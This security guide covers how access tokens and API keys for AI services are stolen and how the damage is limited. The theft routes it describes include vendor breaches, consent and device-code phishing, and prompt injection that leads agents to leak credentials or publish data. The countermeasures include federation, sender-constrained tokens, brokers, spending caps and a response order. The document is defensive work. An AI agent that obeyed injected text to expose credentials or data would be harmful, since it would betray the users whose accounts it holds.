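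An attacker who controls the vendor's servers could still send requests from an approved IP address. The attackers had been inside Drift's AWS environment and might have been able to do this, but they used other machines. Restricting requests to approved addresses would have forced them to work from inside that environment, where Salesloft could catch them. Sender-constrained tokens have a similar effect without a list of addresses.

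Restricting the token itself would have been difficult for Vercel, because Context.ai was an unfamiliar service that nobody had reviewed. Vercel could instead have applied the rule to its own internal systems, so that they accepted employees only from a company network. The attacker would then have needed more than the employee's Google account to reach them.

### Shorter token lifetimes and export alerts

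Refresh tokens can expire a set time after their last use or after the original login. Expiry after 30 days without use is a useful backup protection for abandoned AI tools because it removes forgotten grants. It would not have affected Drift, whose active connections used their tokens constantly.

An expiry limit that counts from the login makes an administrator reconnect the application regularly, even if it is in constant use. If Cloudflare's Drift connection had expired weekly, there was roughly a two-in-three chance that the token would have expired in the four and a half days or so between the attackers' first login and the export. But the export took only three minutes, and they could have done it on the first evening. They might also have collected the new token from Drift's servers, since Mandiant dates the end of the intrusion to 5 September. A weekly login for each integration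 is a lot of work for such uncertain protection.

Alerts on large exports also leave staff little time to act. If Salesforce had alerted Cloudflare the moment the export began, staff would have had just over three minutes to read the message, judge it serious and disconnect Drift. The export happened at 11:11 UTC on a Sunday. Automatically blocking unusually large exports could have worked, at the risk of interrupting a legitimate backup.

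Even a late alert would have let Cloudflare start looking for exposed tokens on 17 August instead of after the notice on 23 August, and the attackers would have had six fewer days to try them. There were also earlier signs. On 12 August, the Drift account connected from a new address and requested a list of every type of record, which a chat agent with a fixed job has little reason to do. An alert on either event would have come four and a half days before the export.

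Vercel could have looked for a similar pattern in reads of environment variables. Software builds read these variables constantly, so Trend Micro recommends learning what normal activity looks like and watching reads by people's accounts especially closely. Vercel's logs did contain the evidence, since Vercel found more victims when it later reviewed them. Future attackers may leave less time to detect them. Vercel judged this attacker highly sophisticated because of the attack's speed, and its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, strongly suspected that AI had helped.

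### Storing secrets so that nobody can read them back

Vercel's customers use environment variables to give their programs settings and secrets, including provider keys. At the time of the attack, each variable was either ordinary or sensitive. Team members could read an ordinary variable's value in the dashboard at any time, but the dashboard stopped showing a sensitive variable's value once someone saved it.

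*Sensitive environment variables are now available*, Vercel's original announcement of the feature, states that all variables are encrypted, although Trend Micro wrote that Vercel stored the ordinary ones unencrypted. Vercel's systems could decrypt sensitive variables only during builds, but they had to be able to decrypt ordinary ones to show them to team members, and the attacker used this ability.

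Developers had to switch on the protection for each variable, and many would not have noticed the option. After the attack, Vercel's command-line program began making new variables for production (the live version of a site) and previews sensitive by default, according to Vercel's release notes. Vercel's *Environment variables now use Config and Secret types* describes a later redesign in which developers choose between Config for readable settings and Secret for passwords, keys and tokens. This choice is clearer than an optional switch, though a developer can still save a key as Config by mistake.

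A new default does not protect existing variables, so Vercel's *Sensitive env vars* tells customers to delete each one and create it again. If the value was readable during the attack, they should also get a new credential from the issuer.

Previews can also expose secrets. A team may create a preview for every proposed change, and Vercel points out in a tutorial that if previews use the same key as the live site, anyone who gets the key from a preview has the production key. A separate key for previews, with a low spending cap if it is a provider key, avoids this.

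Write-only storage does not stop an attacker who can change the customer's program from making it reveal a secret, because the program has to read the secret to use it. The attacker in LiteLLM's October incident did this by adding code to internal projects. Write-only storage could not have saved Drift's tokens either, because Drift's software needed its customers' tokens in usable form, so an intruder who controlled its servers could obtain them.

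Trend Micro notes that when a customer replaces a secret on Vercel, versions of the site published before the change keep using the old value until the customer republishes them. Revoking the old key immediately after saving the new one may therefore break the live site. Deleting the Vercel project does not revoke the old key. The customer should save the new key as a Secret, republish every environment that used the old one, and then revoke the old key with its issuer. If a thief is already using the old key, the customer should revoke it first.

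## Users deceived into handing over a token

The tokens that attackers used against Cloudflare and Vercel came from vendors' servers, but an attacker can also get a token by persuading its owner to hand it over. In a report of 2 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a web page where attackers invited people to apply to join a group of language-model users. According to The Hacker News, the page sent applicants to the real website of a model service, where they copied a block of raw data to paste into the application. The data contained a live access token for the applicant's account.

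The attackers, whom Google calls UNC6993, did not have to break into the model service or infect anyone's computer to do this. After a user logs in, a website usually gives the browser a token so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. This token is a bearer credential, which means it works for whoever holds it, and users can often find and copy it if somebody tells them where to look.

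### Why a real login page does not help

Ordinary phishing uses a fake login page. A careful user may notice the wrong address, and a password manager won't fill in the password. A passkey, a login key stored on the user's device, works only with the site that created it. These protections don't stop the attacks described here, because the victim logs in to the real site and completes any second factor there. A victim who is already logged in may not have to do either.

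Sugue reports that Google recommends phishing-resistant multi-factor login, such as passkeys, against LLMjacking. This helps against imitation login pages, but it would not have protected people who copied out a token after logging in.

An attacker may trick a user into approving a malicious application, entering a code that signs in the attacker's device, or copying a token or login code into a fake page. These three attacks exploit different parts of the login, so a company needs different defences against them.

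### Approving a malicious application

In consent phishing, the attacker registers an application with a platform such as Microsoft or Salesforce and sends the victim to the platform's real approval page. If the victim agrees, the platform issues a token to the malicious application, as OAuth is designed to do.

Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (2025) demonstrated this with Copilot Studio, a Microsoft service for building chatbots, which it calls agents. The attack works as follows:

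1. The attacker builds an agent whose login button asks for approval of a malicious application.
2. The victim follows a link to the agent, which is on Microsoft's own domain and looks much like Microsoft's other Copilot products.
3. The victim clicks the button and accepts the permissions on Microsoft's approval page.
4. Microsoft displays a number, and the victim types it into the chat to finish logging in.
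5. The agent receives the victim's token and forwards it to the attacker.

The victim can then chat with the agent as usual. Microsoft's servers send the token to the attacker's, so a company monitoring its employees' network traffic would see no connection to the attacker. TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* reports that Microsoft acknowledged the technique and classed it as social engineering.

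Criminals have also carried out consent phishing by phone. Google describes a group that called employees and guided them to Salesforce's real set-up page, where the employees approved a modified copy of Data Loader, a Salesforce tool for moving records in bulk. The callers did not exploit any flaw in Salesforce.

Microsoft has gradually limited what employees can approve in Entra, its login service for organisations. A setting introduced in 2020 stops them from approving unverified applications from outside their organisation. Since July 2025, the default policy has also stopped them from granting access to files and shared sites. At the time of Datadog's demonstration, they could still let an internal application read and send their mail. Microsoft had announced a further change for late October 2025. Of the permissions Datadog listed, it would leave only access to OneNote notes open to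 this attack.

By default, any employee can register a new application, so "internal" offers less protection than it seems to. An attacker who takes over one account can register an application and ask the account owner's colleagues to approve it. Administrators who manage applications are even better targets because the policy does not apply to them, and they can approve an outside application for any permission it could use on their behalf.

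### Entering a code for the attacker's device

Device-code login is a part of OAuth that lets a user log in on another device when the first has no convenient way to show a login page. It was originally meant for equipment such as televisions and printers, but a developer might also use it for a coding assistant on a remote server without a browser. The assistant displays a short code, and the developer opens the provider's website on a laptop, enters the code and logs in. The assistant checks with the provider every few seconds and receives its tokens once the login is complete.

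An attacker can start the same process on their own machine and send the code to somebody else. When the victim enters the code and logs in on the real page, the attacker's machine collects the tokens. TrustedSec points out that the protocol assumes the same person sees and enters the code, but does not check this.

*Inside an AI-enabled device code phishing campaign* (Microsoft, 2026) describes attackers using device code phishing on a large scale. They checked that each address belonged to an active account, usually 10 to 15 days in advance, and used generative AI to write emails suited to the recipient's job. A device code expires after 15 minutes, so earlier attackers who put one in an email failed if the recipient opened it too late. These attackers requested a code only when the victim clicked the link, which gave every victim the full 15 minutes. Their page often copied the code to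 the clipboard, so the victim only had to paste it.

The campaign coincided with the rise of EvilTokens, a service that sells device-code phishing tools to other criminals. Microsoft's *Unmasking EvilTokens* (2026) reports that the company and its partners disrupted the service, but device-code phishing continued. ThreatRoundup's *Device-Code Phishers Plant 468 Rogue Devices in 305 Entra Tenants* (2026) relays a November count by the security company Huntress, in which one operation used phished tokens to register 468 fake computers under 326 accounts at 305 organisations. Each registration gave the attackers a longer-lasting credential.

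Developers are a natural target because they often enter these codes for legitimate work and so have little reason to suspect another one. Push Security, a company that sells browser protection, notes that device-code login now serves mainly command-line tools and that any application supporting it can be a target. *Device Code Phishing and Your Codex CLI* (2026) lists OpenAI's Codex and the tools of GitHub, Microsoft's Azure cloud and AWS among those that offer it. *The risks of device code authentication for AI coding agents* (Oren and Edry, 2026) showed in a laboratory how the attack extends to AI coding agents, using the command-line version of GitHub Copilot as an example.

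### Copying a login code into a false page

In the most common OAuth login, the platform first sends the application an authorization code, a short-lived string that the application exchanges for tokens. The code travels through the user's browser in a web address. An application on a company's server must also send its own secret to make the exchange. Anyone with a copy of a program installed on a laptop could extract such a secret, so the platform accepts the code from these programs without one.

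*ConsentFix* (Jennings, 2025) describes a campaign that exploited this. Push Security, where Jennings works, had detected it against several customers. The victims used Google to find an ordinary website, unaware that attackers had compromised it. A fake check that the visitor was human asked for a work email address, and the attack continued only if the address belonged to a targeted organisation. The page then opened Microsoft's real login for Azure CLI, the command-line tool for Microsoft's cloud.

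After the login, Microsoft sent the browser to an address on the victim's own computer, where Azure CLI would normally receive the code. The victim had not started Azure CLI, so the code stayed in the browser's address bar. The page told the victim to copy the whole address and paste it back as part of the check. The attackers then exchanged the code for tokens and gained control of the victim's Microsoft account.

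Connect2id, which makes OAuth software, treats this as a browser-swap attack, in which the attacker starts and finishes the login and the victim completes only the middle part. The attack exploits the step that returns the code to the application. It fails if a genuine program receives the code first, because the attacker needs an unused code.

A coding assistant installed on a laptop cannot store a secret securely either, so its login may be open to the same attack. In Google's user-group case, the copying happened later, after the service had issued the access token, so the attackers could use the token immediately without exchanging anything for it.

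### Which restrictions stop which deception

| Defence | Malicious application | Device code | Copied login code | Copied access token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict which applications users may approve | Stops most cases | No effect on trusted applications | No effect on trusted applications | No effect |
| Disable device-code login | No effect | Stops it | No effect | No effect |
| Require a managed device | No effect | Depends on which device the service checks | Little effect if checked only at login | Little effect if checked only at login |
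| Bind tokens to a device | No effect | No effect | No effect | Stops it |

Restricting employees' ability to approve applications is the main defence against consent phishing, as it would have been against the Vercel employee's unwise but genuine grant. Datadog Security Labs recommends a stricter approval policy than Microsoft's default and advises companies to stop ordinary employees from registering applications. Administrators remain exposed, but they can reduce the risk by using an ordinary account for mail and browsing and their administrator account only for administration.

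These restrictions did not help against ConsentFix because Azure CLI is Microsoft's own product. Jennings explains that every organisation's Entra service trusts it by default and lets it request permissions without an administrator's approval. The November device-code attackers also signed in through a Microsoft application. A company can watch for Azure CLI logins by people who are neither administrators nor developers, but researchers have since found other Microsoft applications with the same weakness.

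Microsoft recommends blocking device-code login wherever possible. Most office workers don't need it. Developers who work on remote servers might, but exempting all of them would leave some of the most valuable accounts open to attack. It is better to exempt only the people and applications that need it, and to have everyone else log in through a browser on the same machine. The block also has to cover each service that runs its own device-code login, because a rule in Microsoft Entra does not stop someone from entering a code on GitHub's website.

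Requiring a managed device, one that the company has set up and monitors, would keep out an attacker's machine only if the service checked the device again after login, when it issues or accepts a token. In the ConsentFix campaign, the victim logged in from their own computer, which could well have been a managed one, and the login record showed the victim's network address. The attackers' addresses appeared only in later activity, from the United States and Indonesia in the cases Jennings examined.

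The check stops device code phishing if it applies to the machine that receives the tokens, but not if it applies only to the browser where the victim enters the code. It must also require more than registration, or the fake computers that attackers registered in November might pass. The check doesn't stop consent phishing, because the malicious application runs on a server that nobody expects the company to manage.

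Sender-constrained tokens, which are bound to a device, would have stopped the false user group if the model service had supported them. They don't help when the service issues the token directly to the attacker, because the service would bind the token to a key supplied by the attacker's own application or machine.

Only the model service could have introduced binding in the user-group case. Many people also pay for AI services through personal accounts, which their employer's login rules don't cover. An employer can at least require a company login for any model account that holds company data.

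### Training and recovery

Microsoft recommends educating users about phishing but gives no figures for how many of these attacks this prevents. A warning may not be enough. Since 2021, Azure logins have included a prompt for users to confirm that they are signing in to the application they expect, yet the device-code campaign still compromised many accounts.

Checking the address before typing a password, the usual advice, doesn't help here because the address is genuine. Staff would need different rules: they should approve an application only if they set out to connect it, enter a code only if their own device has just displayed it, and never copy an address or data from a logged-in page into another website. The last rule is the easiest to follow because most people have no legitimate reason to do this. The rule about codes is harder for developers, who may see an attacker's code while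 setting up a real tool.

Training can still help by getting victims to report what happened. In some of the cases Microsoft studied, the attackers registered a new device within ten minutes. In others, they waited several hours before copying mail or setting up rules to hide messages, so an employee who reports the mistake within an hour or two may still be in time to prevent this.

As in the Vercel attack, the attacker can keep access after the user changes the password. Revoking the user's sessions cancels refresh tokens, but Microsoft warns that access tokens may keep working for up to an hour, so it advises temporarily disabling the account. Any device the attacker registered also stays registered after a password reset, so an administrator has to find and delete it. After consent phishing, the administrator also has to remove the permissions granted to the malicious application.

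## Limiting what a stolen credential can do

A company that blocks one way of stealing its credentials may still lose them in another, so it also needs to limit what a thief can do with them. It can make each credential expire sooner, tie it to one machine, keep it away from the software that uses it, or cap what it can spend. How well each measure works depends largely on whether the thief has taken a copy elsewhere or is still inside the company's systems.

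### Exchanging an identity for a short-lived token

Workload identity federation removes the need to store a permanent key. Cloud machines and build systems can already get an identity token from a service such as AWS or GitHub. This token is a signed statement of which program is running and where. The model provider exchanges it for a short-lived access token.

Suppose a company tests its support assistant every night with an automated job on GitHub. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes three things an administrator has to set up first:

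- The issuer is the service whose signature Anthropic should trust, in this case GitHub.
- The service account is a named identity for the job, with no password and no way to log in to Anthropic's website.
- The federation rule connects the two. It might accept only identity tokens that name the company's test project and its main branch.

The job then gets its access token as follows:

1. GitHub gives the job an identity token that names the project and the branch.
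2. The job sends this token to Anthropic and states which rule applies.
3. Anthropic checks GitHub's signature and compares the token's contents with the rule.
4. Anthropic returns an access token that lets the job act as the service account.
5. The job uses the access token for its model calls and repeats the exchange shortly before the token expires.

With short-lived tokens, there is no permanent key to leave in a container image or a settings file. An access token might still end up in a log, but it will usually have expired before anyone finds it. A short-lived token would have been useless to the Stony Brook thieves who waited weeks to use a key, but the bots that tried one within a minute could still have used it.

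Anthropic's access tokens last an hour by default. An administrator can choose any lifetime from one minute to 24 hours, and the set-up wizard suggests ten minutes. An access token also lasts at most twice the remaining lifetime of the identity token exchanged for it, but never less than a minute. If a job presents an identity token with four minutes left, its access token lasts at most eight minutes. By default, Anthropic also accepts most identity tokens only once, so a thief who copies one of these after the job has used it cannot exchange it for an access token.

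Federation does not stop an intruder who is still on the machine. METR's thief had SSH access and could have requested a new access token whenever the old one expired. But the intruder has to stay connected to do this, so the owner has more time to notice and can end the theft by shutting down the machine.

The rule also has to be narrow, because GitHub signs identity tokens for everyone's projects and its signature alone proves very little. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends exact matches over broad patterns. If a rule accepts every project in a company's GitHub account, anyone who can start a job in the least protected project can get a token. Even an exact rule fails if an attacker controls the approved job, as happened with LiteLLM's release process in October.

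OpenAI introduced its own version on 26 May 2026, three weeks after Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*, its access tokens last at most an hour and expire no later than the identity token they were exchanged for. They do not work with the interface for managing the organisation. An administrator can limit a job's tokens to particular permissions, but if that setting is empty, the tokens carry all the rights of the service account.

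A company that switches to federation also has to delete the old key. Anthropic's software checks for a static key before it tries federation, so a forgotten environment variable can keep a program using the old key without causing an error. OpenAI's Codex tries federation first if federation settings are present. In both cases, an old key that a thief has copied works until the owner deletes it.

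Federation can also remove the need for a company to store credentials with an AI service. Anthropic offers this for agents that need to reach a customer's systems. Claude presents a short-lived token signed by Anthropic, and the customer's system decides what the agent may do. The customer has to check that the token belongs to its own organisation, since Anthropic signs tokens for other customers too.

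### Tokens that work only with a private key

Anyone who steals a short-lived bearer token can use it until it expires. A sender-constrained token also requires proof that the sender holds a particular private key. The program never sends this key, so the key does not appear in logs or pass through routers. Two internet standards describe how to constrain OAuth tokens this way.

RFC 8705, published in 2020, uses mutual TLS to tie an access token to a client's certificate. In mutual TLS, the client and server each present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key, whereas in an ordinary encrypted connection only the server does. The authorization server records a hash of the client's certificate with the access token. When the client uses the token, the receiving server compares this hash with the certificate on the current connection and refuses the request if they differ.

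RFC 9449, published in 2023, describes DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession". The client creates its own pair of keys and signs a short statement for each request. In the earlier example of an assistant reading a customer record, the statement might contain:

```
{
  "htm": "GET",
  "htu": "https://crm.example.com/customers/1042",
  "iat": 1796428800,
  "jti": "EXAMPLE-91",
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
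}
```

The first two lines give the type of request and its address. The others give the time, a unique label and a hash of the token. A thief who finds the token in a log and tries to read customer 1043's record needs a new statement for that address and cannot sign one. If the log also contained the old statement, the server can reject it as out of date or already used.

Mutual TLS works at the connection level, so it needs extra setup wherever a gateway decrypts the traffic and opens a new connection. DPoP travels inside the request and does not require the company to issue certificates, but every client and server has to support the signed statements.

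Both methods stop a thief who has only the token, but not malware that can use the private key on the owner's machine. If the key is in an ordinary file, the malware can copy it along with the token and use both elsewhere. A security chip that never releases the key prevents the copying, though malware can still get signatures from the chip while it remains on the machine. A vendor such as Drift would also have to store its private key separately from its tokens, or an intruder could take both.

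OpenAI made mutual TLS generally available for its API on 29 August 2026. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains that once a company activates a trusted certificate for a project, every request in that project needs an accepted client certificate as well as the usual key or token. Someone who finds only the provider key in a log cannot use it.

However, OpenAI checks the certificate and the token separately, whereas RFC 8705 ties the token to the certificate. Suppose a company's research and support programs have separate certificates, and OpenAI accepts both for the same project. A thief who controls the support program could then use a token stolen from the research program. The company can prevent this by putting the programs in different projects and adding a filter that accepts only the right certificate for each.

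OpenAI also does not check whether the authority that issued a client certificate has since revoked it. If a thief copies a private key, revoking the certificate therefore has no effect at OpenAI. The customer has to change its filter or deactivate the trusted certificate, and deactivating it disconnects every program that relies on it. A company that expects to use mutual TLS in production should practise this before a key is stolen.

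### Keeping the credential out of the agent's reach

A credential broker takes a different approach and gives the agent nothing worth stealing. Anthropic offers one for its hosted agents, as Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes, and Docker builds one into its sandboxes. A broker typically works like this:

1. An administrator stores the credential with the broker and lists the addresses that may receive it.
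2. The broker gives the agent a placeholder, a meaningless string in place of the credential.
3. The agent sends a request that contains the placeholder.
4. The broker intercepts the request and checks its destination.
5. If the destination is on the list, the broker replaces the placeholder with the credential and sends the request on.

If injected text causes the agent to print its credentials, the agent can print only the placeholder. Malware inside the sandbox can likewise steal only the placeholder. Docker's broker can also fetch the credential from a password manager or Amazon's secret store when needed, so the sandbox's settings hold only a reference to it.

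The broker has to decrypt the agent's traffic to read the request and make the replacement. 21st.dev's *Security & limits* describes how its sandboxes trust a special certificate that allows this. Like a gateway, the broker holds the credentials and sees the plain text, so it needs the same protection.

A broker does not stop a harmful request that its rules permit. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, a broker would have attached the owner's token to the request that published the salary, because it was an ordinary type of request to GitHub. Credentials held by a broker need narrow scopes and spending limits for the same reasons as credentials held by an agent.

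Most services expect the credential in a request's header, so a company should let the broker insert it in the body only where a service requires that. If a broker replaces placeholders in the body of requests to GitHub, injected text could tell the agent to post a public comment containing the placeholder, and the broker would fill in the real token before GitHub published the comment. Since 30 June 2026, Anthropic's customers have been able to choose whether the broker replaces placeholders in the headers, the body or both, according to the *Claude Platform release notes* (2026).

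The agent also needs to identify itself to the broker, and 21st.dev uses a temporary token for this. A thief who copies the token can use it only to reach the broker, and only for the credentials assigned to that sandbox. The thief may still make permitted requests until the token expires, but gets no GitHub token or provider key to sell.

### What the model providers offer

Most of Anthropic's and OpenAI's controls against stolen keys are recent. The table gives the dates they were added, taken from Anthropic's release notes and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

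| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Workload identity federation | 26 May 2026 | 4 May 2026 |
| Expiry dates for API keys | 10 September 2026 | 8 July 2026 |
| Address allowlist | 1 October 2025 | 5 November 2026, in beta |
| Monthly spending cap | 22 July 2026 | Available per workspace in December 2026 |
| Usage figures for each key | 4 August 2026 | 29 October 2026, in a beta reporting interface |

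The address allowlist was the only one of OpenAI's controls in the table that existed when the thief took METR's key in March 2026. Advice written before that summer may therefore describe a control as unavailable when an administrator can now set it up in a few minutes.

Expiry dates limit the damage from forgotten keys. LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked after 136 days, but a 90-day limit would have disabled it by then. OpenAI lets administrators set a maximum lifetime for all new keys in a project or organisation. It did not apply expiry to existing keys when it introduced the feature, so the oldest keys, which are the most likely to have leaked, still need replacing by hand.

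An address allowlist restricts a provider key to requests from listed IP addresses. It works particularly well with a gateway, because all of a company's model requests come from the gateway's address. With an allowlist in place, a thief who extracted a provider key through CVE-2026-84377 could not have used the key from a rented machine.

According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a project's own list replaces the organisation's list instead of adding to it, so a project with an old, broad list still accepts requests from those addresses after the organisation tightens its rules. The allowlist covers only API requests, not logins to OpenAI's website, so someone who steals an administrator's login could sign in from anywhere and change the list.

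Restricted keys are useful when a program needs only part of what an account can do. Anthropic's personal and service-account keys, introduced on 27 August 2026, can be limited to one workspace or work in every workspace the linked account can reach. An unrestricted key can also manage the organisation if the account has that right, so a thief with an administrator's unrestricted key could add members. A key stored in a program's settings is much safer if it is limited to one workspace.

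Google's Gemini API has spending caps for each project. Google warns that a project can exceed its cap because billing data can arrive up to ten minutes late, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Google Gemini API Now Has Spend Caps*. On Google Cloud, a program can get short-lived credentials from the metadata service instead of storing a service-account key.

Amazon's cloud normally has programs sign each request with a secret instead of sending the secret, so a copied request is of little use for making new ones. On Bedrock, customers can also have programs use roles with temporary credentials, as Braintrust does for its customers. On the Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service from Bedrock, AWS allows bearer API keys as a simpler alternative, but only for accounts with a specific permission. Administrators can prevent employees from using these keys there by withholding that permission.

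### Spending caps and alerts

A hard spending cap makes the provider refuse further model calls, while a spending alert only sends a message and lets the calls continue. Settings pages do not always make the difference obvious. In May 2024, OpenAI rejected requests that exceeded a project's monthly limit (Willison, 2024, *15th May 2024*). Users later complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Monthly Budget Limit Silently removed*, that a limit had become an alert without notice.

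OpenAI brought back hard caps on spending on 22 July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, an administrator enters a monthly amount and then has to switch on enforcement separately. An administrator who only enters the amount might wrongly believe that the account is capped. Setting a very low cap on a test project and running a few requests past it would show whether the cap is enforced.

A hard cap also has a drawback, because a thief who reaches it stops the company's own programs. A cap on the whole organisation could shut down every product at once. If each project has its own cap, only the programs in the stolen key's project stop. In Anthropic's *Workspaces*, the equivalent of a project is a workspace, which can have its own monthly cap and alerts.

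These caps reset each month. If a thief uses up a $2,000 cap on 30 November and nobody revokes the key, the thief can spend another $2,000 on 1 December. Reaching a cap unexpectedly is therefore a reason to investigate immediately. Raising the cap to get the programs running again could give the thief more to spend.

Since 7 August 2026, Anthropic has also let customers set a budget for a single session of a hosted agent. When the session reaches the budget, it pauses before making further model calls. This limits spending if injected text makes the agent do expensive work, but a thief with a provider key can get around the budget by starting new sessions or calling the models directly.

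### Calculating the possible loss

The cost of stolen model calls depends on three numbers:

```
greatest loss = the smaller of:
    the spending cap
    rate of spending × time until revocation takes effect
```

The cap here means the amount still unspent. If the company has used $1,500 of a $2,000 monthly cap, a thief can spend only $500. The time starts with the thief's first call and includes the hours before anyone notices, the minutes needed to find and revoke the key, and any delay at the provider.

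In the worst of Google's incidents, the thief ran up $1 million in charges. Over eight hours, that would be $125,000 an hour, compared with an average of about $1,200 an hour for METR's thief.

| | Fast theft | METR's theft |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per hour | $125,000 | $1,200 |
| Loss in 15 minutes | About $31,000 | $300 |
| Loss in 8 hours | $1,000,000 | $9,600 |
| Time to use up a $2,000 cap | About 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |

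A spending cap matters most in a fast theft, because people can't respond quickly enough. At $125,000 an hour, even a team that revokes the key within 15 minutes of the first call loses about $31,000. With a $2,000 cap, it loses $2,000 plus whatever the thief spends before the provider's systems catch up. That excess may be small, but a ten-minute delay like the one reported for Gemini could add about $21,000.

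A slow theft is usually hard to notice. Suppose an organisation normally spends between $5,000 and $40,000 a day on evaluations and sets its alert at $70,000. A thief who adds $29,000 a day, as METR's did, will never trigger it. An alert for each project works much better. If the project for one researcher's rented machine normally spends $200 a day, an extra $29,000 a day stands out within the first hour. OpenAI's alerts apply to projects and organisations, not to individual keys, so a machine like this needs its own project.

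Rate limits reduce how quickly a thief can run up charges. Anthropic lets administrators limit how many tokens a workspace can send to and receive from each model per minute. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If a workspace is limited to a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute on that model, a thief can spend at most $12 a minute on it at standard prices, or $720 an hour. Eight hours would then cost $5,760 instead of $1 million. The administrator has to set a limit for every model, since a thief can run several at once.

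A spending cap does almost nothing to protect data when a stolen credential gives access to mail, files or customer records. The attackers who copied Cloudflare's support cases, for example, spent none of its money on AI models. To reduce the harm from this kind of theft, the company has to limit which data each credential can reach.

### The order of response

When a company discovers a theft, the order in which it acts affects how much more the thief can take. These five steps suit most cases:

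1. Revoke the stolen credential with whoever issued it. For an OAuth token, this means revoking the grant or, if the vendor lost everyone's tokens, asking the platform to revoke the whole application's.
2. Remove the attacker's access to the place where keys are issued. This might be the provider's website, a gateway's administration page or a cloud account.
3. Create a replacement and give it only to machines that the attacker cannot reach.
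4. Look for keys, accounts and other forms of access that the attacker created.
5. Review what the attacker did with the credential, including which data they could read.

Revoking the stolen key comes first because every other step takes longer. An IP allowlist is too slow, since OpenAI's can take up to 15 minutes to take effect. Removing the employee who created the key may not work either. Anthropic's older workspace keys and service-account keys keep working after their creator leaves, though a personal key stops working when its owner is removed. If a thief has several keys from one Anthropic workspace, archiving the workspace deactivates them all at once, but archiving is permanent.

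The second step is to stop the attacker from creating another key. Since 15 September 2026, a company's OpenAI administrators have been able to block the creation of new API keys across the organisation. Turning on this block during an incident gives the company time to end the attacker's sessions and reset administrators' logins. Existing keys keep working, so the company still has to revoke the stolen one.

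Replacing a key on an infected machine fails, as it would have at METR, because the attacker can read the new key as soon as the program can. The company has to disconnect and rebuild the machine, or move the work to a clean one, before installing a new credential. The same applies to federation, but because there is no stored key to replace, an administrator has to disable the rule or the machine's identity. Tokens already issued may still work until they expire.

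The list of keys is a good starting point for the fourth step. Anthropic's *API Keys* shows that each entry includes when the key was created and which person or service account created it. OpenAI's *Admin* describes an audit log of user actions and changes to settings. The company needs both the list and the log, because an attacker may create a key, use it and delete it. Some of the LLMjacking attackers did this repeatedly with service accounts.

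Audit logs can also have gaps. OpenAI lost audit log entries for some customers, including records of API keys and service accounts being created or deleted. It began restoring some of the entries on 22 February 2026 but could not recover all the details. For an affected customer investigating a theft from the period with missing entries, the lack of a key-creation entry would not have proved that nobody had created a key.

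Some forms of access do not appear in a list of keys. An attacker with administrator rights could register their own server as a trusted issuer and write a federation rule for it. They could then get new access tokens whenever they liked, even after the company had replaced every key. So the search should also cover issuers, federation rules, service accounts, trusted certificates, allowed addresses and newly added members.

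Usage figures for each key help with the last step by showing when the thief started and how much they spent, but they don't show everything the thief read. If the key could open stored files, or the stolen token could read a mailbox, the company should check those systems' own logs and replace any credentials the thief could have found there, following the same five steps for each.
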